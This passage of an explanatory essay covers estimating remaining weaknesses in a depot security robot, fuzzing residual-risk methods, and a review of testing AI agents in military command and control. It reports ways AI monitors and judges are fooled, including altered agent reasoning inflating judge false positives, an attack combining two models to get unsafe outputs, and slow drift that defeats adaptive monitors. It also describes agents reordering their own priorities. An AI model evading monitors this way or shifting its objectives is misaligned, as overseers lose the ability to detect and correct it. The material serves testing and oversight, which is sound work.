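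At the depot, the owner could record each night's slowest alarm time and use these times to estimate the chance that a later alarm will exceed the ten-second limit. This works only if failures develop gradually. It would not predict the robot missing an intruder entirely, because no slow alarms come before that kind of failure.

### Overlap between teams

The earlier estimate of how many weaknesses two separate teams have missed uses this formula:

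total ≈ (found by team 1 × found by team 2) / found by both

With six and five findings, three of them in common, this capture-recapture method gave a total of ten.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives two reasons why the method fails for automated searches. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the two searches are not statistically independent. Both problems also affect red teams.

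Suppose one team crawled under a tarpaulin and the other under a box. If the owner counts these as the same weakness, the overlap rises from three to four and the estimated total falls to 7.5. The teams have found seven weaknesses by that count, so almost none remain. If the owner instead splits one of the three shared findings into two different weaknesses, the overlap falls to two and the estimated total rises to 15, with six still unfound.

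The lack of independence can cause an even larger error. Suppose the robot has 20 weaknesses. Four are easy, and each team has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. The other 16 are hard, and each team has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. On average, each team finds 5.2 weaknesses, of which 3.4 are found by both, so together they find 7. The formula estimates a total of about 8, so the owner concludes that about one remains, when the true number is 13. A large overlap may therefore only mean that both teams found the easy weaknesses, though a small overlap is still a useful warning that many remain.

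### When the search itself adapts

The most developed estimates of undiscovered failures come from fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* (2018) treats this as a search for new species, where a species can be a newly reached path through the code. The residual risk is the chance that the next input will trigger a bug that nobody has found. Because a new bug also counts as a new species,

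residual risk ≤ chance that the next input finds a new species

Testers can't calculate the left side without knowing the bugs, but they can use the Good-Turing method to estimate the right side from the number of species seen exactly once.

The estimate assumes that the search always draws inputs the same way. In greybox fuzzing, the tool keeps inputs that reached new code and modifies them to reach more, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and shows that it makes estimators designed for ordinary random inputs greatly underestimate the risk. An engineer who trusts such an estimate may stop the search when it should run orders of magnitude longer.

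*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) addresses a separate problem that arises when one input reaches many connected pieces of code at once. In its example, the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches about a thousand new pieces. The Good-Turing formula divides the 1,021 pieces seen once by 100 runs, which gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, and since there are three, their estimate is 0.03.

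With random inputs to eight real programs, the new estimator's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. Estimation was much harder for greybox fuzzing. One existing estimator underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 for every program, while the new one typically overestimated it by a factor of about 30. Overestimating is safer because it leads to wasted testing time rather than false confidence, but with an error this large the estimate is only a rough guide.

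These estimates are even harder to apply at the depot. The red team has only a few hundred attempts in all, whereas fuzzers can run thousands of tests a second. For the robot's neural network, "new code" is also a poor measure of new behaviour, as it was for coverage. Most importantly, the estimates apply to the next input from the same search, and a thief may search differently.

Ecologists face adaptive bias too, for instance when they find a rare plant and then search more closely around it. According to *Assurances in Software Testing*, they can correct for it with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to finds that the search was more likely to include. Software testers still need to develop similar corrections, but they can compare their predictions with what the search finds next. After five nights of testing, for example, the depot's owner can predict how many new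 ways into the depot the team will find in the next five. If the prediction is one and the team finds four, the owner should stop relying on the estimate.

### A model claim for the depot robot

None of these methods supports the sentence "the robot is secure". Suppose one red team has beaten detection software 6.1, the developers have repaired it, and a new team has attacked version 6.2. The owner could then claim the following:

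> The depot robot, with detection software 6.2 and alarm threshold 0.7, detects a person crossing the fence and reports the correct sector within ten seconds. The claim applies in darkness and clear weather, on all ground, with any clutter and in every sector. It covers thieves who have watched the patrols for three weeks and have a van, simple tools and one accomplice, but no copy of the software. Four testers with the same means searched for weaknesses for ten nights (320 person-hours). For each kind of clutter, the robot misses, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 5 percent of intruders who use the best approach the testers found. The claim expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if an event on the retest list occurs.

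The 320 hours include only the new team's work, because the earlier team attacked a different version. Each of the three kinds of clutter needs 59 final trials without a miss, for a total of 177 trials, or about 30 hours at ten minutes each. The 95 percent confidence applies to each kind of clutter separately, and for all three together confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 85 percent.

The claim doesn't cover rain, fog or snow because nobody has finished those tests. A thief can wait for fog, so the owner has to send a guard along the fence on foggy nights.

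Behind the claim is an assurance case. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide such a case into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Their main concern is a case with clear claims and plenty of evidence in which nobody has examined the argument. For the depot, the argument has six steps:

| What the owner must show | Evidence | What would undermine it |
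|---|---|---|
| The robot on duty is the one the team tested | Records of software and settings | An unrecorded update |
| The staged thief resembles real ones | Police reports and a review by the guards | Local thieves turn out to have jammers |
| The team searched well | Its log, and four of five planted weaknesses found | The planted weaknesses were easier than real ones |
| The best approach found seldom works | 177 new trials without a miss | The same climber made every attempt |
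| The testers counted correctly | Separate cameras and guardroom records | The clocks disagree by several seconds |
| A thief gains nothing by waiting for bad weather | Guard patrols on those nights | The guard stays indoors |

The search is the weakest step, because a thief may have a better approach available than any the team found. Finding four of five planted weaknesses is encouraging, but with only five to find, the team's true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 99 percent.

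### AI agents in military command and control

Many systems that armed forces now want to buy are harder to describe than the depot robot. Richard and colleagues studied AI agents in command and control, which means planning and directing military operations. These agents choose their own steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network and promised rigorous testing. The network's agents are meant to scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options.

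To see what testing can establish about such agents, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and from NATO. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and found eight assumptions, all of which AI agents weaken:

| What testers usually assume | How AI agents weaken it |
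|---|---|
| They can divide the possible behaviour into classes and sample each | Agents combine tools and steps in ways nobody listed |
| They know the inputs in advance | An agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | Agents can gain tools and further agents after approval |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | Small differences add up over many steps |
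| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | An agent's memory changes without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | An agent may reorder its priorities |
| A part's behaviour in its own tests is a reliable guide to its behaviour in the whole system | Agents exchange free text that nobody could specify beforehand |
| A person can supervise the system and intervene | Fast, unpredictable decisions leave little time |

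In one of the review's illustrative scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships. At a change of watch, it passes on its own inferences together with the observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart. These inferences affect what the agent does next, but its software version hasn't changed, so current practice does not call for a retest. The depot robot would have the same problem if it learned from every patrol, and "version 6.2" would no longer be enough to identify it.

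The researchers see some promise in driving's method of declaring an operational design domain (ODD) and sampling scenarios from it, but they doubt that it transfers directly to military command and control. Engineers can specify weather, road types and speeds in advance fairly well, while the conditions of a military operation are much harder to specify. Command and control also has adversaries who try to manipulate the system. An ODD can still limit the scope of a claim there, but testers can infer little from the share of it they have covered about how the system will perform against an enemy who chooses the conditions.

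Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about whole systems. They think it could support four narrower claims if the methods behind them mature. The first is that an agent is trustworthy in a stated role and context, such as proposing plans but not issuing orders. The second is that testers can recognise unsafe steps even when the final answer looks fine. The third is that software blocks certain actions, such as moving a unit without authorisation, before the agent carries them out. The fourth is that results normally vary by a stated amount when testers run the same task many times from the same starting memory.

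Each of these has its own difficulties. Testers often use a second AI model to judge an agent's steps. In one experiment the review cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised such judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. A blocking rule works only if someone can state it exactly, which is easier for "never move this unit" than for "follow the commander's intent". A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. In another experiment the review describes, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe results 43 percent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time.

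The review includes no tests. It infers the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, and notes that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. It drew its interviewees from personal contacts, and many of its proposed remedies come from preprints and have not been tried in command and control. The point about memory is still convincing, because an agent that stores what it learns does change between tests. The four narrower claims are less certain to hold up in practice.

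### When to test again

US Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101 (2024) requires programme managers to decide which events after fielding will trigger new operational tests. The test strategy must list the measures that need re-evaluation as the system gains new sensors or data and as the threat changes. It must also include a plan for noticing relevant changes in the design or the environment. The manual does not set numerical thresholds for retesting, so each programme must choose its own.

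For the depot, the list might be:

| Event | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The system changes | New detection software | Ordinary scenarios, all known attacks and a new search |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Thieves elsewhere use smoke canisters | That attack, with variations, in every condition of the claim |
| The opponent changes | Someone steals a robot of the same model | The search, by a team with a copy of the software |
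| The site changes | Workers pave the gravel in the east | Tests on the changed ground |
| The expiry date arrives | None of the above | A review of the threat model and a shorter search |

The claim needs the date because the owner may not hear about the other events. Suppose thieves in the region invent a new way to beat the robot once every 18 months on average. If these inventions appear at random, the chance of at least one within t months is 1 − e^(−t/18). That gives 15 percent after three months, 28 percent after six and 49 percent after a year. Six months, as in the model claim, is a compromise between this risk and the cost of another search. Nobody knows the true rate, so the owner should shorten the period after a surprise.

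Repeating every test after every small update would be wasteful. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing change control plans from US medical device regulation, where they authorise a limited range of modifications in advance. The depot's plan could allow new text on the guardroom screen but not a new alarm threshold. For systems that learn, they suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved version and regularly running it on a sample of live inputs. If its outputs differ more and more from those of the system in service, the old test results are losing their value.

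### What monitoring can add

Monitoring can reveal unannounced changes and limit the damage. At the depot, these changes include slower alarms, more false alarms, or people who approach the fence and turn back when they see the robot. DoD requires test organisations to support the monitoring of fielded systems, which can include automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

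A robot's alarm log does not include the intruders the robot missed, so the owner needs a second source, such as vibration sensors on the fence, to find them. If the sensors register ten climbs in a year and the robot reported eight of them, the owner knows of two misses. Both the robot and the sensors may still miss an intruder who digs under the fence.

Opponents can also exploit the monitoring itself. Richard and colleagues warn that a monitor which keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour may come to treat a slow deterioration as normal. A thief could, for example, leave a tarpaulin near the fence and move it a little every night until the movement no longer counts as unusual. The researchers therefore recommend keeping a fixed baseline alongside the changing one and preventing opponents from learning the alarm thresholds.

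Unannounced staged intrusions are useful in years when thieves may not have tried to get in, because the owner knows the staged intrusions happened and can count how many went undetected.

### Exercises, combat and independent testing

US policy has moved towards choosing which systems to keep based on their performance in exercises and combat. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, for example, plans to use results from exercises such as Falcon Peak when it buys equipment. Meanwhile, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which tests weapons independently, has shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

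Hegseth's reasons were that some of the office's work was redundant and that it hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The limits of testing are also a good argument for this position. A staged opponent can only imitate the way a real enemy chooses his methods and adapts, and by the time a long test ends, troops may no longer use the version that was tested.

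Defenders of independent testing reply that a red team could find a weakness in a week, with less harm than discovering it in combat. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. Combat records are also hard to interpret, because nobody controls the conditions and a successful decoy may leave no trace. Exercises are easier to control, but the people who run them may want the equipment to succeed.

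Independent testers also keep the test data that developers must not see, and DoD Manual 5000.101 makes the Director responsible for approving exceptions to its rules for programmes that the office oversees. With half the staff, the office has to review requests for exceptions less thoroughly, take longer or review fewer of them.

Independent testing doesn't have to prevent urgent purchases. Richard and colleagues distinguish evaluating a system from deciding whether to field it, which also depends on military need, cost and schedule. A commander can accept a system with a known weakness if the alternative is worse, and troops who know about the weakness can guard against it.

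How much testing a system needs before deployment depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a cheap drone fails on a reconnaissance flight, the army usually loses only the drone, so it can reasonably learn from losses and change the design. If an enemy deceives an agent that advises commanders across a theatre of war, many units may act on the error before anyone notices it. Such a system needs testing by an independent red team before deployment, and further tests whenever the system or the enemy changes.
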